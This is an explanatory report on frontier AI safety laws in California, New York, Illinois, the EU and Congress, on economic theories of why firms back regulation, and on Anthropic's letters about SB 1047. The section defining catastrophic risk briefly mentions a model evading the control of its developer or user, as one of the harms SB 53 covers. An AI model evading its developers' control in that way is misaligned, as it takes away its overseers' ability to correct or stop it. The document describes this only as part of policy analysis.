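# Frontier AI labs' positions on safety legislation, and what explains Anthropic's support for it

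## The companies, the laws and three explanations

Frontier AI safety legislation aims to prevent catastrophes from the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025, the European Union has its own rules, and bills are pending in Congress and Massachusetts. The rules apply to a few frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic has publicly backed more of these measures than OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, and people who follow the industry disagree about why. Some attribute its support to its leaders' convictions, some to marketing, and some to an effort to help write rules that will hurt its competitors.

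### Five frontier labs

The five companies differ in what they do with their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model, change it or switch it off. Publishing the weights gives up most of that control, because anyone can then copy and retrain them.

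OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, sells subscriptions to the chatbot ChatGPT and access to the GPT models behind it. It keeps the weights of its best models private, though it published those of two smaller models in August 2025. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff and led by Dario Amodei, sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and programmers and does not release their weights. Google, whose chief executive is Sundar Pichai, builds its Gemini models into its search engine and cloud services. It keeps Gemini's weights private but publishes those of Gemma, a family of smaller models.

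Meta, run by Mark Zuckerberg, earns nearly all its money from advertising on services such as Facebook and Instagram. From 2023 it published the weights of its Llama models, which were then its best. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sells the chatbot Grok and has published the weights of some older Grok models. It has been part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

### What the laws regulate

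All of these laws focus on *catastrophic risk*, the risk of mass death or injury, or of very large damage, from one incident. Each law sets its own thresholds. California's SB 53 has the most influential version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis of the bill, sets out in full. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover job losses, or a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people one at a time.

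Other measures define the harms they cover differently. SB 1047, the California bill that came before SB 53, used the term "critical harm", with a damage threshold of $500 million and an open category of "other grave harms" of comparable severity (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The European rules are broader still. They also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS.

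SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to CSIS, New York adopted the same test. Outsiders often have to estimate the computing power behind a model, so it is not entirely clear which companies meet the test. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the computing threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI. But the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic among the companies that the similar Illinois law covers, so the CSIS count is best read as a minimum.

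A *safety framework* is a company's written policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them. Several labs wrote one before any law required it. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes his bill, SB 53, as turning those voluntary commitments into law. Under SB 53 a large developer must publish its framework, comply with it, justify any material change within 30 days and make no materially false statements about it. The law does not specify how good the framework has to be. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

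SB 1047 would have gone much further. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid causing critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Before training a model, they would also have needed the ability to shut down every copy under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he objected that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. The state laws that followed rely mostly on disclosure.

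An *independent evaluator* is an outside body that tests a company's models or checks its safety practices. The Illinois law requires large developers to hire auditors who assess whether the company complies with the law, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a more intrusive requirement, under which outside evaluators would test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). An auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework without learning whether the model was dangerous. Both kinds of requirement have been hard to keep in a bill. According to CSIS, legislators in both California and New York included third-party checks and later removed them. The European code of practice, which AI developers may sign to show they comply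 with the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluation but exempts models similar to ones already considered safe and companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It can come with strict federal rules, weak ones or none, so a company's support for preemption is hard to interpret without knowing what would replace the state laws. The *moratorium* that Congress considered in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years without replacing them with a federal safety law. Later proposals combine preemption with federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June 2026. The draft itself, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), combines federal control over state laws on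 AI model development with transparency rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

Two of that draft's backers, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then led a narrower bill, introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In their announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors promise a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again with an override of state laws.

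A signed law may not be in force yet, and as of early December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only one of the three that developers have to obey. The accounting firm KPMG lists it as in effect since January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. She signed the final version in March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk gives its starting date as January 1, 2027. Most of the Illinois law starts on the same day.

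| Date | Measure | What it would require | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sept 2024 | SB 1047 (California) | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, shutdown capability, a safety framework, yearly outside audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 | California Legislature; California Governor's Office |
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium (Congress) | No enforcement of states' own AI laws for up to ten years | Congress dropped it | CSIS |
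| July 2025 | Code of practice (EU) | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports and, with exceptions, outside evaluation | Open to signature; signing is voluntary | CSIS |
| Sept 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 1, 2026 | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection; KPMG |
| Dec 2025 | Executive order on state AI laws (President Trump) | A federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court; possible limits on funding to states | In effect, but it does not itself repeal state laws | CSIS |
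| Dec 2025–March 2026 | RAISE Act (New York) | Published safety framework, disclosures to the state, incident reports | Enacted; starts January 1, 2027 | Axios; Davis Polk |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (House draft) | Federal transparency rules and audits, with three years of preemption | Discussion draft; fed into the FRONTIER Act | Roll Call; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| July 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois) | Published safety framework and independent compliance audits | Enacted July 6; most of it starts January 1, 2027 | WSGR Data Advisor |
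| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (House) | Risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under one national standard | Went to two House committees on July 23 | LegiScan; Capitol Releases |
| July 2026 | AI provisions of an economic development bill (Massachusetts) | Independent evaluators to test the most capable models | Senate passed them; the House version lacks them; talks must end by January 5, 2027 | Mendelsohn |
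| Sept 2026 | Senate draft (Congress) | Duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models, preemption | Still under negotiation in mid-September | Stan |

### How a company takes a position

The clearest evidence of a company's position is a formal letter to a legislator, committee or governor. It has a date and a signature, it usually gives reasons, and it refers to a particular version of the bill. In California, committee staff sort these letters into support, opposition and conditional positions. "Oppose unless amended" means the sender will drop its opposition if the bill's author makes certain changes. "Support if amended" means the sender will support the bill if certain changes are made.

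Those conditions can reshape a bill. The committee analysis of SB 53 lists changes that the bill's author accepted "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, he dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis also cautions that some groups may not have had time to update their positions, since the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before. Two companies that appear to disagree may therefore have been responding to different drafts.

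Much of the companies' other influence on legislation is indirect. They employ lobbyists, whose federal disclosure filings list the bills they worked on and the total spent but need not state which side they took. Companies also belong to trade groups, which lobby for their members, often without naming them. The SB 53 analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet as opposed unless amended. A member can benefit from its trade group's letter without ever signing one itself. Campaign money influences legislation more slowly, by helping to decide who will vote on the next bill.

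A company can also try to influence public opinion. In summer 2026, Anthropic paid for a survey of 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts. The MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) gives July 20 as its release date, four days before the state Senate passed its AI provisions. Because of its sponsor and timing, the poll is better evidence of a lobbying effort than of what voters think.

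A company's silence on a bill is harder to interpret than a letter. The company may be content with the bill, may be leaving the lobbying to a trade group, or may dislike the bill but not want to be seen fighting it.

### Three explanations for support

The *belief explanation* is that a company supports a law because its leaders think both that the risks are real and that the law reduces them. A chief executive can fear AI and still oppose a bill because they think it would not help, so evidence of fear is not enough to establish this explanation.

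The *commercial-positioning explanation* is that a company supports a law because supporting it publicly attracts customers, staff or investors. A bank may prefer to buy from an AI supplier with a reputation for caution, and a researcher who worries about the technology may turn down a better-paid job elsewhere to work for such a company. The company can gain these benefits even if the bill fails.

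According to the *regulatory-advantage explanation*, a company supports a law because it expects the law to burden its rivals more than itself, or to forestall a worse law. A lab that already publishes a safety framework has little more to do when publication becomes compulsory, while a rival without one has to create it. Forestalling a worse law, by contrast, might benefit the whole industry, because a mild law this year can reduce the pressure on legislators to pass a harsh one next year.

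Critics often call this *regulatory capture*, which means regulation shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The two ideas overlap, but capture refers to the resulting law and regulatory advantage to a company's reason for wanting it. A law that a company backs for selfish reasons could still benefit the public.

All three explanations can be true at once. Leaders who believe in the risks may build a company that attracts like-minded staff and cautious customers, adopt safety practices early, and then find that a law requiring those practices costs them less than it costs anyone else. The natural way to judge how much each motive contributes is to ask whether the company would have taken the same position without it. But if belief and commercial advantage would each have been enough alone, removing either one changes nothing, and both appear to contribute nothing. Cases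 where the motives favor different positions are therefore better evidence than cases where they favor the same one.

All five labs want customers, good staff and acceptable laws, so those shared aims don't explain why Anthropic has supported more of these measures than its rivals. An explanation has to identify a factor that is stronger at Anthropic, or that pushes Anthropic toward a law and the others away from it.

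## When a company gains from a law that binds it

A law that raises a company's costs can also raise its profits if its competitors' costs rise sufficiently more than its own. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described it as a route to monopoly profits, because a company that makes its competitors' products more expensive to produce can sell more, or charge more, without improving its own products or production. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) applied the idea to legislation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*. In their analysis, it made no difference whether the company raised those costs itself or got a government to do it.

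When a law raises rivals' costs, they supply less and the market price rises. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Among rivals' costs, marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, matters most because it determines how much they will supply at a given price. A one-time legal fee does not change the marginal cost of a company already in the market, but it can deter a newcomer, which must expect to recover all its costs before entering is worthwhile. Salop and colleagues call keeping newcomers out a "better buy" than burdening established rivals, which have more to lose and will spend more to defeat the law.

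Their analysis also lets an investigator rule out raising rivals' costs as a motive for supporting a law if the law is not a plausible way to do so. Ruling out that motive would not prove that the law's supporters had the public good in mind.

### Two companies under one law

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, worked out how large the cost difference has to be for a company to gain, while trying to explain why some American companies lobbied for climate legislation that would raise their own energy costs.

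In her model, two companies sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price falls as their combined output rises. If their outputs are q1 and q2, the price is A − q1 − q2, where A stands for the strength of demand. A law adds a compliance cost of c1 per unit for company 1 and c2 per unit for company 2. Ignoring other production costs, company 1's profit is q1(A − q1 − q2 − c1).

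For any given output by its rival, company 1 does best by producing (A − q2 − c1)/2. Company 2 faces the same problem in reverse. Only one pair of outputs satisfies both conditions at once, and in it company 1 produces

(A − 2c1 + c2)/3

and earns the square of that number. Its own cost counts twice and its rival's once, so the law raises company 1's profit only if c2 is more than double c1. Being somewhat better prepared is not enough. Nor can both companies gain, since each would need a cost below half the other's.

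Here is the arithmetic with A set at 12:

| Cost per unit, company 1 | Cost per unit, company 2 | Price | Company 1's output | Company 1's profit | Company 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no law) | 0 (no law) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 18.8 | 5.4 |

When the two companies' costs are equal, both lose. When the rival's cost is exactly double, company 1 earns the same as before. Company 1 gains only in the third case, where its cost is 1 and the rival's is 3. It then sells more, at a higher price, and earns about 18.8 instead of 16.

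In that last case company 2 loses 10.6, nearly four times what company 1 gains, so it would be willing to spend far more on lobbying. The company that gains therefore usually needs legislators who want the law for their own reasons. Kennard reaches a similar result in the full model, where both companies offer campaign contributions to a lawmaker who also has policy views. As the lawmaker's own desire for regulation falls to zero, so does the supporter's contribution, while the opponent keeps paying. A company that stays quiet about a bill with no chance of passing might still have profited from it.

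Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest power company, opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the standard imposed much higher costs on its biggest competitors, which ran older natural gas plants, and it joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard in 2007. That cost advantage could explain Xcel's change of position even if its managers' views on the climate stayed the same.

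Kennard also tested the argument on the cap-and-trade bill the US House passed in 2009. She counted a company as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it, and she estimated compliance costs from the importance of coal where each company was based. Companies with a larger share of competitors in coal-dependent areas were more likely to support the bill. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the rate of support was about 70 percent above usual. A company's own location made no statistically detectable difference. These are correlations, and headquarters are an imperfect guide to where a company uses energy. The supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy* reports a random check of 100 companies, in which about 15 percent had no production that matched their headquarters location.

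The AI industry has more than two competitors, which makes it easier for a company to gain from the law. The supplement shows that with N companies in the market, a company profits from the law if its compliance cost is below (N − 1)/N of its rivals' average, which is half for two companies and four-fifths for five. With more than two companies, several can gain at once. If there are five companies, again with A at 12, and one has a compliance cost of 1 while the others have 2, the better-prepared company's profit rises from 4 to 6.25. With only two companies, the same cost ratio would have left it no better off. On this reasoning, a lab would not need a very large lead in safety to benefit from a safety law.

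But c1 and c2 are costs per unit sold, and the costs of a disclosure law are mostly fixed. Publishing a safety framework costs about the same whether a chatbot has a thousand users or a billion. A strict duty of care might push a company to screen every request for attempts to build a weapon, which would be a cost per unit. Kennard's arithmetic therefore fits a strict duty of care better than it fits a disclosure law.

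### Fixed costs and small competitors

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) argues that large companies support strict rules because fixed compliance costs can drive smaller competitors out of business.

Their leading example is tobacco. When Congress debated giving the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes in 2009, smaller manufacturers such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill hardest. Philip Morris, the industry's largest company and the maker of Marlboro, was its loudest supporter, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law imposed testing and reporting requirements and advertising restrictions on every manufacturer. Macedoni and Weinberger point out that a company five times the size of its competitor does not need a compliance team five times as large. A $500,000 compliance cost could bankrupt a business with $2 million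 in revenue but would barely affect one with $200 billion.

In their model, every company's costs rise, the least profitable companies close, and the survivors divide up the customers. The largest survivors gain enough business to outweigh the added cost, but mid-sized ones do not. A rule that raises only per-unit costs, in the same proportion for everyone, gives no company a reason to lobby for it. Companies in this model can gain even when they all pay the same compliance cost, whereas those Kennard describes gain because they can comply at lower cost than their rivals.

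To test this, the two economists had to find out which side companies were on, which federal lobbying reports often leave out. Searching for words like "support" would misclassify too many reports. One company reported its support for a resolution that disapproved of an environmental finding on greenhouse gases, which meant it opposed regulation. In other reports, "opposition" appeared only in a measure's title. So they sorted a sample by hand into support for stricter rules, opposition, and unknown. In the 2024 draft of *Lobbying for Regulations*, this sample had 3,086 reports, of which 1,265 had no clear position. The economists then trained a machine-learning model on the sample to label the rest.

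The published results cover more than 20,000 reports, which the model classified with 86 to 87 percent accuracy. With capital held constant, companies at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than companies at the 25th. The link between sales and support was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed.

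The 12-point figure evidently depends a good deal on method. In the 2024 draft, the model labeled 97 percent of about 34,000 reports as supportive. The draft's main estimates, which did not hold capital constant, associated a tenfold increase in sales with less than one extra percentage point of support. The direction of the finding was the same in both versions.

Macedoni and Weinberger also checked other reasons a large company might welcome rules. It might lobby to shape their details, use its support to advertise the quality of its products, or be building a reputation for responsibility. They used lobbying expenditure, research spending and ratings of environmental, social and governance performance as rough measures of these motives. Each was sometimes associated with more support for regulation, but the link between size and support did not change when they accounted for these measures.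 This counts against marketing as the reason for the general pattern, but it is much weaker evidence about any single company. It also doesn't show whether belief explains the support, because the tests don't measure what executives think about the harms in question.

Size alone doesn't predict which AI companies most support safety laws. Google and Meta have far more revenue than Anthropic but are not the keenest supporters. The study's other main finding was that companies with heavy physical investment and debt tended to oppose regulation, while those with mostly intangible assets were more favorable. This is hard to apply to frontier labs, which sell software but depend on data centers that cost billions of dollars.

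The larger problem for the fixed-cost argument is that some AI laws exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties, for instance, start at $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold has only lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, so the law is unlikely to push it out of the market. The largest companies then bear most of the cost without losing any competitors. A complete exemption can even give the advantage to the exempt companies. Kennard studied foreign competitors that a domestic law did not reach, and her proof in the supplement shows that their profits always rise as the law gets stricter. It also becomes harder for the covered companies to gain. If a law covers all five competitors in a market, a company gains if its compliance cost is below four-fifths of the average for its rivals. If the law covers only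 three of them, the company's cost must be below two-fifths of the average for the other two.

The argument that the law deters newcomers fails for the same reason. In another extension of the model, with two incumbents, a law can keep newcomers out only if the newcomers expect compliance costs above two-thirds of the incumbents' average. A start-up can expect much lower costs than that until its revenue reaches the $500 million threshold. At that point, the $500,000 bill from the tobacco example would be 0.1 percent of its revenue. Compliance could cost several times more without ruining the company.

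With an exemption like this, regulatory advantage can explain a lab's support for the law in only two ways. The lab may find compliance cheaper than the other large labs do, or it may be trying to avoid something worse.

### Forestalling a harsher law

Kennard's formula can also show when a company should accept a law that reduces its profits. Suppose a mild law would cost each of two companies 1 per unit and a strict law would cost each of them 2. With A at 12, each company earns 16 with no law, 13.4 under the mild law and 11.1 under the strict one. If defeating the mild law would certainly lead to the strict one, both companies should support the mild law. If defeating it might instead mean no law at all, a company should support the mild law only if it puts the chance of the strict one above about 52 percent.

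So two labs with the same costs and the same opinions about the dangers of AI could take opposite sides because they disagree about what legislators will do next. That could explain a split over one bill. It less naturally explains why one company has been more supportive over several years, since that company would have had to be consistently more worried than its rivals about future legislation.

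### When regulation helps everyone it covers

In the models so far, a law burdens some companies more than others. But a company may also want a law because it cannot otherwise rely on what another company will do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer first makes the system safe to some level, and the specialist can then make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and each pays for its own work. The cost of that work grows with the square of the improvement.

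In the simplest version of the model, one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and an improvement of x costs x². Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. The model then gives these results:

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
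| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak floor, set just below the safety level the two would have reached without any law, makes the product slightly less safe. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist does all the safety work and makes almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak floor on the specialist alone has this effect however the two divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

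Minimum safety requirements for both the developer and the specialist, set above what each would do voluntarily, leave both companies better off. Each company's safety work benefits the other, but neither considers that benefit when deciding how much to do. They would like to promise each other to do more, but once the developer has done its part, the specialist profits by doing less than it promised, and the developer can anticipate this. A law makes the promise credible, which the researchers suggest may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation.

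These two companies are business partners who share revenue, though, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for it, and a customer who leaves one may go to the other. The reasoning could still apply to the labs if an accident at one would damage confidence in all of them, or if each would gladly test its models for longer provided the others did the same, but the model includes neither situation. The argument also doesn't explain why the labs disagree, since a law that helps every company it covers should attract support from all of them. It mainly helps explain why a company that wants more safety might ask for a law instead of acting alone.

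### Support as a signal

Backing a safety law can also give outsiders indirect evidence about a company's safety work. Customers and job applicants look for such evidence because they cannot easily inspect the work themselves, and a company that accepts binding rules seems likely to have less to fear from them.

Whether the inference is sound depends on how much the support costs the company. Imagine a bill that will pass only if a certain company backs it. Backing it would win the company new business worth 3. Complying would cost the company 1 if it is careful and 5 if it is careless. Only a careful company would gain overall by backing the bill, so customers can infer from its support that it is careful. Now suppose that the company's backing would raise the bill's chance of passing by only 20 percentage points. Backing the bill would then add only 1 to a careless company's expected costs,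 which is less than the 3 it would gain. A careless company would therefore back the bill too, and customers could no longer infer from the support that the company is careful.

By this standard, a general call for regulation that names no bill is very weak evidence, and so is endorsing a bill that is certain to pass or certain to fail. A company also gives up little by endorsing a law that requires what it already does, though the law may be expensive for a rival. The form of the support matters too. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) notes that economic models of lobbying cover contributions, information and advocacy, and of these a letter of endorsement generally costs the least.

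Support that requires a company to give something up is better evidence that the company is careful, but it does not show that its leaders are sincere. A careful company may have calculated that a good reputation is worth the sacrifice. Asking who could see the support is a better way to tell conviction from marketing, because a private conversation with a legislator attracts no customers but can change a bill as much as a press release can.

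### Early investment

Belief and regulatory advantage are the hardest pair to tell apart, because belief can create the advantage. If leaders who fear a catastrophe pay for safety work before any law requires it, their company has a low c1 in the two-company model. They may then support a law out of conviction or because it will cost their rivals more, and they could write the same letter to a legislator in either case.

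Climate policy shows the same pattern. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026) found in *Corporate Climate Lobbying* that US-listed companies spend an average of $195,000 a year lobbying for climate policy and $267,000 lobbying against it. Those that lobby for it produce more green innovation, and those that lobby against it have more carbon-intensive businesses. A company could fit this pattern because it cares about the climate or because it wants its clean technology to pay off.

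A company might even make the investment with a later law in mind. Macedoni and Weinberger describe a 2018 model by Grey in which a firm first invests in clean technology and then lobbies for stronger environmental protection to win market share. Safety work that a lab began years before anyone proposed a law is hard to explain as preparation for one. But that work still lowers the cost of complying when the law arrives, so its timing is better evidence of how the company got its advantage than of why it supports the law now.

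The advantage may not fade as other companies prepare. In the supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy*, both companies can invest ahead of a law, and their compliance costs become equal only if investing is equally expensive for both. A company whose leaders value safety work for its own sake, or whose researchers accept lower pay to do it, could behave like one that invests more cheaply and stay ahead. If its rivals did catch up, the regulatory-advantage explanation implies that it should become less enthusiastic about new laws.

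The motives would lead to different behavior mainly when a law would hurt a company more than its rivals, or when the company did not expect outsiders to see its choices. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation alone.

| What to look for | Belief | Commercial positioning | Regulatory advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill that would cost the company more than its rivals | Supports it if it would reduce the risk enough | Supports it if the publicity is worth the cost | Opposes it, unless a worse bill is likely |
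| Lobbying that the public cannot see | Matches the public position | Weaker than the public position, or absent | Follows the company's costs, whatever it says in public |
| Amendments the company requests | Make the law better at reducing risk, even at some cost to itself | Remove expensive duties but keep the bill's headline purpose | Cut its own costs and leave its rivals' costs in place |
| Which developers the law should cover | Any that could build a dangerous model, whatever their revenue | Little interest | Those that would find compliance most expensive |
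| A choice between a mild law and a strict one | The strict one, if it would work better | Whichever its customers and staff prefer | The mild one if it wants to forestall the other; the strict one if that would hurt rivals much more |
| Support starts to cost the company customers, investors or political favor | Continues | Fades | Continues only while the law is worth more than the lost goodwill |
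| Rivals catch up on safety practices | Continues | Moves on to something that still sets the company apart | Weakens |

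## Letters to California about SB 1047

SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties on frontier labs than later disclosure laws did, so supporting it was a bigger commitment. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and its text kept changing while companies sent letters about it. Anthropic sent two letters, four weeks apart, about versions of the bill that differed in important ways.

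### The bill before and after August 2024

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, describes the bill before the main changes. The bill then applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

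Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and identify tests sufficient to support that assurance. Developers had to be able to shut a model down, but not copies that other people had downloaded, and the committee told open-source developers that the bill would not put a kill switch in their software. From 2028, no covered model could go on sale without a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor.

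A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, accredited the auditors, advised the attorney general on violations, and charged fees to cover its costs. The attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model that cost $500 million, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

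The bill also contained rules with little connection to catastrophes. It required cloud companies to collect identifying information from customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also required cloud companies and AI developers to publish uniform prices.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved an amended bill on August 15. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the main changes removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones, and changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Reasonable care is an old common-law test of how a sensible person would have behaved, so a developer could meet it and still have an accident.

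Under the Legislature's final text, a court judging reasonable care would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols. Annual audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June draft. But the auditor would only write a report, and a developer would no longer need a certificate before releasing a model. The maximum penalties would keep the same percentages but apply them only to the cost of computing power, and the state could collect them only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

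### Anthropic's requests

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. The letter is headed "support if amended", but Anthropic stated that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised its support only if legislators made all its proposed changes. If they made only some, Anthropic said it "may or may not support the bill".

Anthropic's main objection was to *pre-harm enforcement*, which means penalties or court orders against a developer before any harm has occurred. It proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would publish a protocol and decide what went into it. The state could act against a company that had no protocol, ignored its protocol or lied about it, but could not object to the protocol's contents. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else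 had misused the model. Anthropic acknowledged that courts would not hold a laptop manufacturer responsible for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI is different because a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

The letter contains 15 requests, the first six of them major and the rest, by Anthropic's description, minor. This is how they compare with the final bill:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Result |
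|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general can seek an injunction for any violation | Partly adopted |
| After a catastrophe, let the quality of the protocol count in judging reasonable care | It counts | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models | No Division; the agency updates the computing thresholds, but also issues guidance and binding rules for audits | Partly adopted |
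| Drop the uniform pricing rules | No pricing rules | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Checks remain | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements about the protocol or failure to follow it | Also protects reports of other violations, and of dangerous models that break no law | Refused |
| Stop expecting exact, reproducible test plans before training | Developers record enough detail to replicate tests before release, "as and when reasonably possible" | Partly adopted |
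| Make sure outsiders can test a model before the developer has completed the required tests | Using a model only for reasonable evaluation does not trigger the pre-release duties | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Civil penalties only | Adopted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and drop its open category of other grave harms | No such exclusion; the open category remains | Refused |
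| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the Division | Developers publish it, and also send the attorney general a copy and a yearly compliance statement | Adopted |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors remain | Refused |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a computing threshold | Partly adopted |
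| Replace deletion of a model's weights as a remedy with secure storage of a few copies | No mention of deletion or secure storage; a court can order any relief it finds appropriate | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

Of Anthropic's fifteen requests, five were adopted, five were partly adopted and five were refused, though they were not equally important. Anthropic got most of what it wanted on penalties and the new agency, the subjects it argued about at greatest length.

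The legislators limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked on one point. Anthropic would have let the state take action against a company that lied about its protocol, whether or not anyone was hurt. Under the final bill, the attorney general could get an injunction against such a company, but could collect the main civil penalty only if the violation had led to harm or an imminent threat.

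### The letter to the governor

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21 in a letter signed by Dario Amodei. Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He wrote that it had improved so much that "we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

Amodei saw three main benefits. First, companies would have to adopt protocols and be honest about them. Some companies had no protocol, and nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs. Second, liability that depended on the quality of a company's protocol would encourage companies to write good ones. Third, both measures would push companies that were building more powerful models to also invest in the science of reducing risk. Compliance looked "feasible" to him for a company like Anthropic.

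Amodei still worried that detailed safety standards might return through the state agency's binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its general duty of reasonable care. He saw the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm as another "vector for overreach". He also thought that the 72-hour deadline was too short and the whistleblower rules were open to abuse, and he was concerned that the bill still required checks on cloud customers. He expected these burdens to be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously.

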